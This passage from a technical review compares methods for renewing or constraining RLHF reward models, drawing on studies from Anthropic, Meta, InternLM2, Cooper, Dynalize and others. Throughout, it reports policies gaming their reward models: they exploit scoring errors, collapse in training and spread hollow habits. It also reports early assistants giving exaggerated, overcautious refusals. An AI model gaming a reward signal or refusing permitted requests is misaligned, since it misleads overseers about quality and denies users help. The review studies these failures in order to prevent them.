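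This is plausible but untested, and the comparison of intervals used one seed. The comparison also did not isolate the effect of the interval, because shorter intervals moved the KL reference more often, which gave the policy more freedom to drift.

### Revising the reward model after every batch

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) took the opposite view of the retraining interval. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, they write that periodic retraining helps more as the interval shrinks, until training so many new models becomes impractical. They therefore kept adjusting the same models instead of training new ones.

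The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and the reward model was about the same size. A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the labellers. It chose between answers at random, with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula gives, so its labels included some of the inconsistency of real ones. Asghari and colleagues compared four procedures:

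- In the offline version, all the comparisons came from the starting model, and the reward model was then fixed while the policy trained.
- In the periodic version, a new reward model trained on all the data after every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, and the policy restarted from the beginning.
- In the online version, both models carried on and changed slightly after every batch of 64 comparisons.
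- The exploration version added a method for choosing which answers to compare.

In each cycle of the online version, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the simulator compares two of the answers to each prompt. The reward model takes one training step on those 64 comparisons. The policy then takes one step on the same prompts, learning from the compared answers and from the answers that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest. It takes a second step on 64 new prompts, using only the reward model's scores. The policy therefore makes two updates for every update of the reward model, whereas in Wolf and colleagues' experiment it trained for 6,000 steps between revisions.

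#### How many labels it saved

The exploration version attaches 100 small extra networks to the reward model. They start from different random values, so their predictions differ most where the labels so far leave the answer uncertain. For each prompt, the program sends the simulator the pair of answers on which these predictions vary most. Asghari and colleagues give the example of a question about the sentiment of a comment. The reward model would learn almost nothing from comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment", but it would learn which sentiment people consider correct from comparing "positive" with "Neutral".

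This version matched the offline version trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore reflects the combined effect of short intervals, new labels on current outputs and a better choice of questions. Asghari and colleagues give no separate figure for the interval.

They also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels by extrapolating a curve fitted to runs of at most 200,000 labels. The projection holds only if the offline curve keeps the same shape up to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as in the largest run.

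#### What kept the training from collapsing

Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, despite frequent revision. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse, or lowering the learning rate to delay it, gave a worse policy than their own solution.

That solution adds a small positive number, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, to the signal that trains the policy. Without the nudge, the signal for each of two answers is the reward model's probability that it would beat the other, minus one half. If the reward model gives the first answer a 70% chance, the signals are +0.2 and −0.2. A nudge of 0.05 raises them to +0.25 and −0.15.

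They show that the nudge prevents the collapse but don't explain why. One likely reason is that making one answer less probable must make other text more probable, and nobody may have compared that text. With the nudge, the total push on the two answers is positive, so the policy stays closer to the kind of answer it has just written and the reward model has just scored.

A second safeguard limits how quickly the policy can change. The KL penalty pulls the policy towards an anchor, a running average of its own recent parameters:

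new anchor = η · old anchor + (1 − η) · current policy

If η were 0.99, the anchor would trail the policy by about a hundred updates. The policy can move any distance over a long run, but it can't move far in a short time. Ackermann and colleagues' moving reference is similar, but it stays fixed for a whole stage and then jumps to the current policy.

The simulated labels arrived immediately, which human labellers could not match. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 310 batches. If people needed an hour for each batch, pausing training until the labels arrived would add about 13 days. If training continued in the meantime, each correction would arrive late, and the delay could cause overshooting. Anthropic retrained the reward models of its early assistants only about once a week.

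The same simulator both supplied the labels and judged the final policies, so a bias in its judgements would have improved the results instead of showing up as an error. Asghari and colleagues also developed each procedure by trial and error and deliberately left out details needed to reproduce it, which makes it hard to tell how fair the comparison was.

### Fresh labels, restarts or the size of the update

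The experiments changed several things at once, as the table shows.

| Procedure | New comparisons per revision | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues, best version | 1,000 | trained again on all data | restarted |
| Ackermann and colleagues | none | trained again on old data | carried on |
| Asghari and colleagues, periodic | 25,600 | trained again on all data | restarted |
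| Asghari and colleagues, online | 64 | adjusted by one step | carried on |

Fresh labels explain part of the disagreement. Ackermann and colleagues collected none, so retraining more often gave their reward model no new information about what the policy was doing and only updated weights that were already very close to one. Their result is therefore weak evidence against frequent revision with new labels. The lack of labels explains why shorter intervals didn't help, but something else must have made the results worse.

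The repeated resets could well explain that. Asghari and colleagues' policy learns directly from the reward model's comparison of two answers, so it has no critic to retrain after each revision. In Ackermann and colleagues' comparison, resetting the critic and optimiser without changing the reward model did no harm (60.0% with the reset, 59.6% without), but that version didn't test resets at short intervals. Varying the interval with GRPO, which needs no critic because it compares several answers to the same prompt, could test the explanation. Ackermann and colleagues used GRPO for their largest policy, but they varied the interval only for a smaller one with a critic.

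Restarting the policy is different from resetting its critic. Wolf and colleagues needed restarts to get good results, while Asghari and colleagues' online policy did well without them. This may be because Wolf and colleagues' policies had thousands of steps to exploit each reward model, while Asghari and colleagues' policy had two. But Wolf and colleagues also used much smaller reward models and only 1,000 labels in the first round, so their policies had far more errors to exploit. The comparison therefore doesn't show that short intervals make restarts unnecessary.

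The size of the update could matter too. Retraining a reward model from scratch can change its scores abruptly, while a single training step changes them only slightly, so the policy can track the changes, as in two-timescale theory. Small steps also allow small batches of labels. Sixty-four comparisons are far too few to train a new reward model, but they can improve one already trained on thousands.

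None of these experiments separates the effect of small updates from the effect of fresh labels. Asghari and colleagues' online reward model always had both, and Ackermann and colleagues' had neither. The earlier online methods collapsed, which suggests that training with both can still fail if the rule for updating the policy is wrong.

A cleaner test would fix the total number of labels and the amount of policy training, then vary the interval between reward model updates, once making small adjustments to the existing model and once fully retraining it. Repeating both versions with only old labels would show how much of the benefit comes from new information. Each combination would need several seeds, because differences of a few percentage points in win rate are about as large as the variation between Ackermann and colleagues' repeated runs.

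## Early Anthropic assistants, Llama 2 and InternLM2: reward models renewed in rounds

Human labellers, unlike simulated ones, need time to read and compare answers, so Anthropic, Meta and the developers of InternLM2, a Chinese language model, worked in rounds. In each round they collected comparisons of recent outputs, trained a new reward model and trained a policy against it. They described these procedures between 2022 and 2024, for models much weaker than today's.

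### Anthropic's weekly rounds

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful of two possible replies at each turn. In separate "red-teaming" conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two.

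The reward models were less likely to pick the answer that people preferred when both answers in a pair had high scores. Good answers are harder to tell apart, their scores lie closer together, and the training data contained few of them. New labels directly address only the shortage of good answers in the data.

To test how far a policy could exploit this weakness, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and used the other only to check the results. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that reward model. This test can't detect errors that both reward models share, so overoptimisation may have started earlier.

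To address this, Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, and added these comparisons to the existing ones. They then trained a new reward model and a new policy on the enlarged data, instead of continuing with the old models. In later controlled tests by Wolf and colleagues, pooling the data and restarting the policy also worked best. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers more alike, Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers talk to several versions at once, taken from different rounds and stages of training.

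Anthropic updated the models roughly once a week for about five weeks. This added 22,000 comparisons, all about helpfulness, to the 96,000 already collected. Each week therefore added about 4,400, less than 5% of the existing set, so one week's labels probably changed the reward model only slightly.

Bai and colleagues converted the crowdworkers' choices between assistants into Elo scores, as used in chess. A lead of 174 points means people prefer the higher-rated assistant 73% of the time. Assistants from the weekly rounds scored clearly higher than those trained only on the earlier data, but they also had about 20% more data and better training settings.

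A controlled experiment removed both advantages by giving two runs the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. In one run, every comparison came from the first assistant, which had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. In the other, the comparisons came in equal thirds from that assistant, the weekly rounds, and rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers (usually 16 here) and shows only the one that the reward model scores highest. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

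Newer comparisons therefore helped even with the same amount of data. The experiment doesn't show that a week was the right interval, because no run used a different one. Bai and colleagues also think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so the newer labels may have been more accurate as well as more relevant.

More rounds would not have fixed every fault. At an earlier stage, many policies responded to anything remotely sensitive with exaggerated caution, for instance by recommending therapy to anyone who expressed slight displeasure. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply in the red-teaming conversations, so the policies could learn from the data what to avoid but little about how to respond well to a harmful request. A flat refusal was probably enough for a very good score, and another week of the same labels would not have changed that. Bai and colleagues partly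 solved the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts. They also planned to change the labelling question by asking crowdworkers to choose the best reply instead of the most harmful one.

### Llama 2: 14 batches and five versions

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta used far more labels. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model and rated how much better the chosen answer was. They delivered 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch contained 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356. Even after three months of collection, the last batch enlarged Meta's own data by 21%.

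Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used them to train five successive versions of its chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Most of these versions relied on rejection sampling alone. Meta sampled several answers to each prompt from the latest version, kept the one that the best available reward model scored highest, and trained the next version on the chosen answers. This limits the reward model's staleness, because it scores only answers from the chat model as it was at the start of the round.

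Meta later added PPO, then the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. During a PPO run, the policy keeps changing while the same reward models score it. Each run had 200 to 400 iterations of eight updates, or 1,600 to 3,200 updates in total. For the largest model (70 billion parameters), an iteration took about 330 seconds, so a run lasted about 18 to 37 hours. New labels arrived weekly, so the policy could complete a whole run before the next batch.

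Up to the third version, Meta trained each Llama 2 chat model only on answers sampled from the version before it. This made the third version, RLHF-V3, worse at writing rhyming poems, though it was better overall. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. It reports that this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures.

The loss of skill was related to the policy's training data. A reward model can only select from the answers it is given, so if the latest version of the policy rarely rhymes well, even a perfect reward model will have few good rhymes to select. Keeping old comparisons for the reward model, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, would not bring those rhymes back.

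Meta could check for general decline without collecting extra labels. In each round of labelling, annotators compared answers from the new version of the model with answers from the previous one, so the same labels trained the reward model and tested the policy. However, an overall win rate can rise while a single skill gets worse. Meta noticed the problem with rhymes by reading the outputs.

The successive versions improved against ChatGPT. The improvement was larger when Meta's own reward models scored the responses than when GPT-4 did, but GPT-4 still preferred the last version more than 60% of the time. How much of the improvement came from renewing the reward models is unknown, because the amount of data and the training method changed too.

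### InternLM2: quick patches and slower revisions

Weekly labelling can leave an exploit in place until people have labelled enough new answers. In *InternLM2 Technical Report*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) describe three rounds of PPO in which they revised the reward model through a "fast path" for quicker corrections and a "slow path" for ordinary labelling. Both paths belong to the slow loop because they revise the reward model.

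The fast path targets exploits that somebody has noticed. After each round, Cai and colleagues looked for patterns that had earned high scores without making the answers better. To expose each pattern, they paired answers from early in the round with answers from late in it, and added these pairs to the reward model's training data. They report that 20 to 100 pairs were enough to largely stop the reward model from rewarding the pattern, but give no figures for the effect.

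A hundred pairs would be only one for every 24,000 in the reward model's main training set of 2.4 million. The claim is still plausible if the exploit is distinctive, because ordinary comparisons would then contain hardly any examples of it, and so little would contradict the patch. The reward model is also already trained, so it doesn't have to learn what a good answer is from the patch.

Answers from early and late in a round differ in many ways, and the late ones may be more detailed as well as more exploitative. Unless the pairs are chosen carefully, a patch could train the reward model to penalize detail. Patches also don't fix exploits that nobody has spotted.

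The slow path aims to improve the reward model in general. Professional annotators compared answers the model gave before reinforcement learning, early in PPO and late in PPO. Labelling took so long that Cai and colleagues started each round with whatever comparisons were ready, which might not include any of the current round's answers. In the delay equation given earlier, a lag of one revision halves the largest stable correction. Patches need so few labels that they can be ready for the next round.

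Replacing a reward model mid-project can also change the scale of the scores, and a wider spread weakens the KL penalty. Cai and colleagues therefore added a term to the reward model's training that grows without limit as a score approaches −5 or 5. This kept scores within a known range, so the team didn't have to retune PPO for each new reward model.

They also initialized the critic as a copy of the reward model and trained it for 50 iterations with the policy frozen, before running PPO for about 400 iterations. This preparation should reduce the critic errors that Ackermann and colleagues later saw after each change of reward model, but it requires some extra computation per revision.

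### Refreshing a reward model without new labels

Human labelling is the slowest part of all these procedures. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) tried to update a reward model using only the policy's new outputs. They trained a reward model and a policy in the usual way, retrained the reward model with the help of the policy's answers, and trained a second policy from the original starting point. All their experiments used LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023.

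They tested two methods. The first trains the reward model to represent what two answers to the same prompt have in common and to discard superficial differences. The reward model still learns preferences only from the original human comparisons.

The second method makes synthetic comparisons. The policy generates ten answers to a prompt, and a program groups them by meaning. If the largest group contains at least half of the answers, the program takes the highest-scoring answer from that group as the preferred one and a random answer from another group as the rejected one. Otherwise it skips the prompt.

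The table gives the percentage of answers that judges preferred to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Test | Ordinary PPO | Shared meaning | Synthetic comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, simulated judge | 46.8 | 49.1 | 50.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, human judges | 55.1 | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| LLMBar, simulated judge | 47.5 | 48.5 | 50.5 |
| Vicuna, simulated judge | 57.5 | 61.3 | 62.5 |

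Both methods beat ordinary PPO on every test, but the differences are small. LLMBar has 100 prompts and Vicuna has 80, so the best gains on those two tests amount to three or four prompts. AlpacaFarm has 805 prompts, but its PPO results come from an earlier paper, and different people may have judged the two sets of answers.

The synthetic labels were not very accurate either, matching a simulated annotator's choices 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Lang and colleagues also tried having the old reward model label pairs of new answers. Those labels contain no new information about what people want, yet the resulting policy scored 48.9% on AlpacaFarm with the simulated judge, a gain of 2.1 points compared with 3.4 for the full method. Much of the benefit may therefore come from simply training a second time.

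This approach also risks degradation, because the labels come from the policy and the old reward model. If the policy gives the same wrong answer six times out of ten, the program will treat that answer as the preferred one. The preferred answers were also longer, averaging 510 characters against 449 for the rejected ones. Repeating the process could strengthen a bias towards length, but Lang and colleagues refreshed the reward model only once, so their results don't show whether it would.

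The filter also removes many of the prompts where new human labels would help most. It rejected a question about what to add to a fruit salad because the policy's answers varied too much, but kept a request for synonyms of "tenacious". The method works best on prompts with a settled answer, and prompts about taste or tone usually don't have one.

### How much staleness the developers measured

Developers have claimed more about reward-model staleness than they have measured. *Llama 2* cites earlier work for its claim that reward-model accuracy "can quickly degrade" if the reward model isn't trained on samples from the new policy. Lang and colleagues make the same claim in similar words and cite *Llama 2*. Lambert writes that the need for comparisons from the current family of models "is not well documented", and points to early Claude models and Llama 2 as projects that trained in several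 stages.

A reward model's accuracy can fall on new batches for reasons other than staleness. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test pairs from the first assistant, 70% of those from rejection sampling and 67% of those from the weekly rounds. It had trained on data from all three sources, so staleness can't easily explain the drop. Bai and colleagues attribute it to better answers being harder to rank.

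Meta's figures show how large that effect can be. Its helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where they rated one answer "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those rated "negligibly better" or "unsure". The close pairs became much more common as the chat model improved. If a batch contained equal numbers of these two kinds of pair, the reward model would be right about 68% of the time. If only a quarter of the next batch were clear cases, its accuracy would fall to about 61%, even though it judged each kind of pair as well as before. The 50–60% accuracy that *CharacterFlywheel* reports on new batches may also reflect closer pairs rather than a worse reward model.

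A better test would use an old reward model and a new one, trained on equal numbers of comparisons, to judge the same recent pairs. The difficulty of the pairs would then affect both models, so if the new one did better, that would be better evidence that the old one had become stale.

Anthropic came closer to measuring the problem by comparing the Elo gains its reward model predicted during a training run with those calculated from crowdworkers' choices. The predicted gains were much larger. However, the predictions were based on conversations that other models had produced, to which the policy added only the last reply, whereas crowdworkers talked to the assistants under test throughout. When Bai and colleagues had the reward model judge the crowdworkers' own conversations, much of the gap disappeared. The remaining gap is evidence that the reward model overrated the policy, but it doesn't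 show how quickly the error would have grown without a revision.

The scores from Meta's reward models generally matched the ratings that three annotators gave to each answer. Meta also scored the policy with a separate reward model trained on public data, in case the policy was exploiting those reward models, and saw no divergence. *Llama 2* suggests that regularly renewing the reward models may have prevented divergence. That may be right, but testing it would require a comparable run without renewal.

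### Newer recipes

Some more recent descriptions don't include a cycle of human labelling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RLHF in production as a continuing process in which developers update their comparisons, test prompts, safety rules and reward models, but the description gives no interval between updates.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models after pretraining, uses an existing public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and collects no new annotations. It takes its prompts from the dataset that Anthropic released in 2022 but does not train on the human labels. The developers also considered prompts from HelpSteer3, a newer public dataset with broader and more complex instructions, but the reward model had difficulty scoring answers to them consistently. They therefore chose prompts that suited the reward model. A developer with its own labellers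 could instead have improved the reward model to handle the harder prompts.

The recipe also subtracts a length penalty from the reward, which adjusts the training signal without retraining the reward model. The developers tracked the reward on Arena-Hard v2, a separate set of prompts. This can show whether a rising score carries over to other prompts, but checking whether people agree with the score would require independent labels.

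## Reward models updated inside a run: which stay accurate and which collapse

Anthropic and Meta needed about a week to collect each batch of human labels. But when a maths problem has a known answer, a program can label the policy's solution almost immediately, so developers can revise the reward model after every policy update. Researchers tried this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with small policies. Some reward models stayed accurate, but one model's accuracy fell to roughly that of guessing, even though all its training labels came from an answer key.

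### One right and one wrong solution per problem

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a policy and a reward model together on maths problems. The reward model takes the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the solution is to be right. In each training step, the policy writes 16 solutions per problem and is updated using their scores. The reward model is then updated once, so the revision interval is a single policy update.

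A reward model can be useful even when the answer is known, because Math-Verify, the program that compares final answers with the reference, often can't parse an answer in an unusual format. On a set of labelled solutions, Hong and colleagues found that 345 of the 360 it accepted were right, but so were 204 of the 738 it rejected, more than a quarter.

Cooper builds its training pairs to allow for Math-Verify rejecting some correct solutions. The positive example is one of the policy's own solutions, picked at random from those that Math-Verify accepted. To make the negative example, an assistant model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, since a solution that Math-Verify rejected might well be right. If Math-Verify accepts the rewrite, the assistant tries again, and if no valid pair results, the reward model isn't trained on that problem. A few negative examples may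 still be right, because Math-Verify would also reject a rewrite that kept the correct answer but garbled its format.

The table gives the average accuracy on five maths tests.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(These averages come from the separate test scores, because two that the paper prints for Qwen don't match them. It gives 38.9% for the fixed reward model.)

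In the Qwen run with the fixed reward model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 while accuracy fell. The policy had learned to produce outputs that scored well whether or not they were correct. Under Cooper, the training reward stayed near 0.5.

Hong and colleagues also tested Cooper's reward model throughout the run on VerifyBench, a fixed benchmark of labelled solutions. Its accuracy stayed at about 89.7%, varying by less than half a point, so updating at every step did not degrade it on this benchmark. However, the fixed reward model scored 89.4% on the same benchmark, and the policy trained with it collapsed while Cooper's did not. The two scores were so close that they would hardly have helped predict which policy would collapse. Accuracy on the policy's own recent solutions would have been a better test.

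Cooper's advantage over training on the Math-Verify checker alone is only about half a point. Updating the reward model prevented a collapse, but a developer could also have prevented it by dropping the reward model and training on the checker. Cooper also needs the checker to find its positive examples, so as it stands it can't be used on tasks without one. The experiments didn't vary how often the reward model was updated, and an update every ten steps might have worked just as well.

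### Correct labels in the wrong proportions

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model that scores unfinished solutions, because checking only the final answer doesn't show which step of a long solution went wrong. Given a prefix, meaning the solution up to some point, the model estimates how likely the policy is to finish with the right answer. A step that raises the estimate earns credit. To train the reward model, a program marks the final answer right or wrong, and every prefix of that solution gets the same label.

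A reward model of this kind can become wrong even about text it has seen before. The policy may be unable to finish a half-solved equation at the start of training but finish it easily later, so the correct estimate for the same prefix changes. Gao, Chen and colleagues therefore updated the reward model during the run, using the policy's latest solutions and the program's verdicts.

On Llama-3.2-1B, the simplest method of updating the reward model during a run failed. The reward model's accuracy quickly fell towards chance, and the policy did worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. The updates themselves caused this degradation, even though they used fresh labels from an independent checker.

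Gao, Chen and colleagues blame imbalanced labels. In the main training runs with this model, only about 8% of solutions were right. A reward model can fit such data well by giving every prefix a low score, but then it can't distinguish a promising step from a bad one. On very easy problems, where most solutions are right, it can instead give every prefix a high score, with the same result.

They propose two ways to restore the balance. Both use μ, the share of the policy's solutions to a given problem that are correct. If nine out of ten are correct, μ is 0.9.

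- Dynamic loss weighting multiplies the influence of each right solution by 1 − μ and of each wrong one by μ. The nine right solutions then count 0.1 each and the wrong one counts 0.9, so the two groups have equal weight in total. If all ten are right, the reward model learns nothing from the problem.
- The adaptive difficulty boundary adds log(μ/(1 − μ)), here about 2.2, to the reward model's score before turning it into a probability. A score of zero then already predicts success 90% of the time, and the reward model only has to learn how a solution differs from the usual one for that problem.

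The two methods have nearly the same effect at first. Ignoring a safety margin in the formula, a right solution with a score near zero pulls on the reward model with a force of 0.1 under the adaptive boundary, and a wrong one with a force of 0.9, the same numbers as the weights. This may be why either method alone was enough to stabilise training. Using both worked best, although the one wrong solution then starts with nine times the total pull of the nine right ones.

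For another policy, Qwen3-0.6B, average accuracy on five maths tests was 15.4% with unbalanced updates and 16.7% with both balancing methods. An older type of reward model for partial solutions, also updated without balancing, gave 14.7%. So unbalanced updates did not ruin every run. All these policies also learned directly from the check on the final answer, which limits the harm a bad reward model can do. No figure is available for a frozen reward model on Qwen, so the comparison with freezing depends on Llama-3.2-1B, which remained very weak at maths under every method.

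Cooper avoids this issue by training its reward model on one right and one wrong solution to each problem, which keeps the two balanced however good or bad the policy becomes.

### When the tasks change too

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, let the policy, the reward model and the tasks all change during a run. They trained agents to operate a computer, to play a text-based household game and to write code. In the first two settings, the reward model is a language model that reads each step the agent takes and votes on it three times, +1 for a good step and −1 for a bad one. A check at the end gives the outcome O, which is +1 for success and −1 for failure. The reward for a step is

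R = O + λ · (average vote)

where λ is normally 1. The policy trains on R, and each vote earns R multiplied by the vote. A +1 vote therefore pays off when R is positive, and a −1 vote when R is negative.

The reward model's supervision thus comes partly from the verified outcome and partly from its own votes. With λ at 1, the votes can cancel the outcome but can't reverse it. If the task failed and two of the three votes were positive, R is −1 + 1/3 = −2/3, which is still negative. With λ at 4, R would be −1 + 4/3 = +1/3, a positive reward for a failed task.

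Wang, Xie and colleagues tried both values, 1 and 4, when training the reward model on the household game. Raising the value from 1 to 4 lowered the model's accuracy at predicting outcomes from 62.4% to 60.2%. Its accuracy on individual steps rose from 55.5% to 57.4%, but a stronger language model supplied the labels for that test, so the test measures agreement between models.

Even with λ at 1, the outcome can't correct every mistake, because the training algorithm compares the three votes on a step with one another. If all three votes on a bad step are positive, the reward model learns nothing from that step, even when the task fails. It may still improve through other steps on which its votes were split.

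If the policy succeeds in more than 80% or fewer than 20% of its attempts at a task, a language model makes the task harder or easier, using a summary of the reward model's criticisms. The new version replaces the old one only if the success rate moves in the right direction without passing the opposite limit. Wang, Xie and colleagues proved that one-sided outcomes also unbalance the reward model's training. Adjusting the difficulty therefore helps to balance that training, as the weights did for the prefix-value model.

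| What changed during training | Computer tasks: policy | Computer tasks: reward model | Household game: policy | Household game: reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 40.4% | 55.2% | 39.0% | 59.6% |
| Policy | 48.3% | 55.2% | 51.1% | 59.6% |
| Policy and reward model | 49.6% | 57.6% | 55.6% | 61.1% |
| Policy, reward model and tasks | 52.1% | 60.4% | 60.2% | 62.5% |

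The policy columns show success on tasks like those in training, and the reward-model columns show accuracy at predicting outcomes. Each addition helped, and the reward model improved slightly.

In the coding experiments, the reward model writes unit tests, which are small programs that check the policy's code. The dataset's own tests determine which of these unit tests are correct. On LiveBench, a public benchmark, training the reward model raised the share of correct unit tests from 27.8% to 73.3%, but the policy's accuracy rose only from 38.8% to 40.0%.

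### Written penalties around a frozen reward model

Counselling replies and short stories have no answer key. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, left the reward model for such tasks frozen and revised a list of penalties around it. Every five training steps, their method, Dynalize, gives a large language model 32 of the policy's recent responses with their scores. This model, called the proposer, looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour and can add one new penalty to the list. A smaller language model checks every response against the whole list, and the policy trains on

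reward = reward-model score − 0.5 · (number of penalties triggered)

Dynalize checks for problems on a schedule, but the penalties it adds or removes depend on the policy's current behavior. A penalty stays on the list until a step in which no sampled response triggers it. Training continues while the proposer runs.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on each task and measured quality with outside benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for stories.

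| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, step 200 | Stories, best | Stories, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In the run without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell. Stopping that run at its best checkpoint would still have given a worse policy than the run with penalties had at step 200.

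The habits were often trivial in a single response. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Under Dynalize, "Okay" spread just as quickly until a penalty for it was added to the list.

That delay depends on how common a habit is. Each sample has 32 responses, two from each of 16 prompts, and a proposal requires evidence from at least two prompts. Suppose a habit appears at random in 5% of responses and the proposer never overlooks it. About 47% of samples will then contain enough evidence, so the average wait is about two proposals, or ten training steps. If the habit appears in 1% of responses, only about 4% of samples will, and the average wait is about 125 steps, so a rare but serious fault could easily last more than half the run.

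Baldo and colleagues also tried retraining the reward model on the habits that Dynalize had found. They added about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred response had a high score and triggered no penalty. Accuracy on the test set hardly changed (78.5% before, 78.6% after). When they trained a new policy against the revised reward model, quality again rose and then fell while the score climbed, and the policy developed mostly different habits.

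One revision was not enough, even with thousands of examples of known faults. But the old reward model and a language model chose the winners in the new pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how well 15,000 fresh human comparisons would have worked.

The benchmark results also need some caution. Dynalize gained most on the part of MindEval that marks down repeated phrases and formulaic replies, which is close to what many of the penalties target, though it gained on the other four parts too. Three of the paper's five authors had helped create MindEval.

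### A controller that reacts to drift

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) also kept the reward model frozen in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*. Their model compares answers along three dimensions instead of giving each answer one score. The dimensions emerged from the training data, and one roughly contrasts helpfulness with verbosity.

At each step, the program measures how much the policy's answers to the same prompt vary on each dimension and calculates each dimension's share of the total variation. If the policy starts exploiting one dimension, that dimension's share should grow. Drift is the KL divergence between the current shares and those at the start of training.

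When drift passes a threshold, a controller reduces the weight of any dimension whose share has grown, raises the other weights and strengthens the KL penalty. Suppose three dimensions begin with equal shares, then one grows to 60% while the others shrink to 20% each. At the controller's strongest setting, that dimension's weight falls from 1 to 0.43 and the other two weights rise to 1.29. Once drift is back below the threshold, the weights gradually return to 1.

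The results come from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares the policy's answers to general prompts with reference answers, and the score is adjusted for length. After three passes through the training data, the policy won 56.5% of comparisons with the controller and 52.8% without it. After five passes, the difference was 8.7 points. With a smaller reward model, the controller raised the win rate by 4.0 points after three passes and 10.9 after five. After one pass it made almost no difference, presumably because there was little to correct. The three dimensions contributed more than the controller, since a version with a single dimension won only 44.2%.

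When the threshold was very low, the controller reacted too early and the policy did worse than with no controller. Umer and colleagues explain that concentrating on one dimension is sometimes right for the policy, and a controller that reacts too early pulls it back towards where it started. The controller can also overshoot, because it repeats its correction at every step above the threshold. In the example, if the shares haven't responded by the next step, the weight falls again, from 0.43 to 0.16. Umer and colleagues do not prove that the process settles, and they say that badly chosen settings could make it oscillate.

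The controller measures drift with the frozen reward model's own scores, so it can detect an imbalance among the three dimensions but can't tell whether the scores are wrong. A policy that exploited all three dimensions equally would leave the shares unchanged. All the main experiments started from one older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### A frozen judge that held up

Some frozen judges last for a whole run, including the one described earlier from *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. The policy trained with that judge improved from 72.2% to 76.8% accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the answer key. Random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't account for the gain.

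The judge estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, without seeing the reference answer. It averages over both orders of the options, "correct" and "incorrect", because language models tend to favour an option for its position. Before training began, the developers adjusted the judge's probabilities using independent labels on 1,024 solutions from other models, and they changed nothing afterwards.

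Cooper's fixed reward model failed on the same kind of problem, and differences in relative model size and training length could explain why. The judge that lasted has about 26 billion parameters and the policy it trained has 1.7 billion, whereas the reward model and policy in Cooper's Qwen experiment were about the same size. The run with the larger judge also ended after 100 steps of 256 solutions each, while Cooper's fixed reward model broke down around step 120, with batches at least twice as large. A longer run might have exposed weaknesses in the larger judge as well.

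The judge was less reliable on problems that the starting policy mostly failed. It gave solutions to these problems an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. When trained on these problems alone, the policy scored 74.1% on MATH500 with the judge and 75.3% with the answer key, a difference that could be chance. The difficulty of the problems probably caused the overconfidence, so even a judge that isn't stale can fail when a developer changes the training problems. FuturixAI, the company that ran the study, also built the judge.

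### Independent labels or frequent revision

Independent labels are not enough by themselves to prevent collapse. In the prefix-value experiment, the reward model that collapsed and the ones that stayed accurate all learned from the same checker during the run, and only the balancing differed. This rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis that the source of the labels matters more than how often the reward model trains on them.

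A developer can also improve on a frozen reward model without fresh labels. Dynalize and the drift controller used no human labels or answer keys during training, and neither did the reweighted retraining that Ackermann and colleagues tested on simulated preferences. But a frozen reward model is a weak baseline when the policy exploits it for a whole run. None of these studies included a version with fresh independent labels, which might have done much better.

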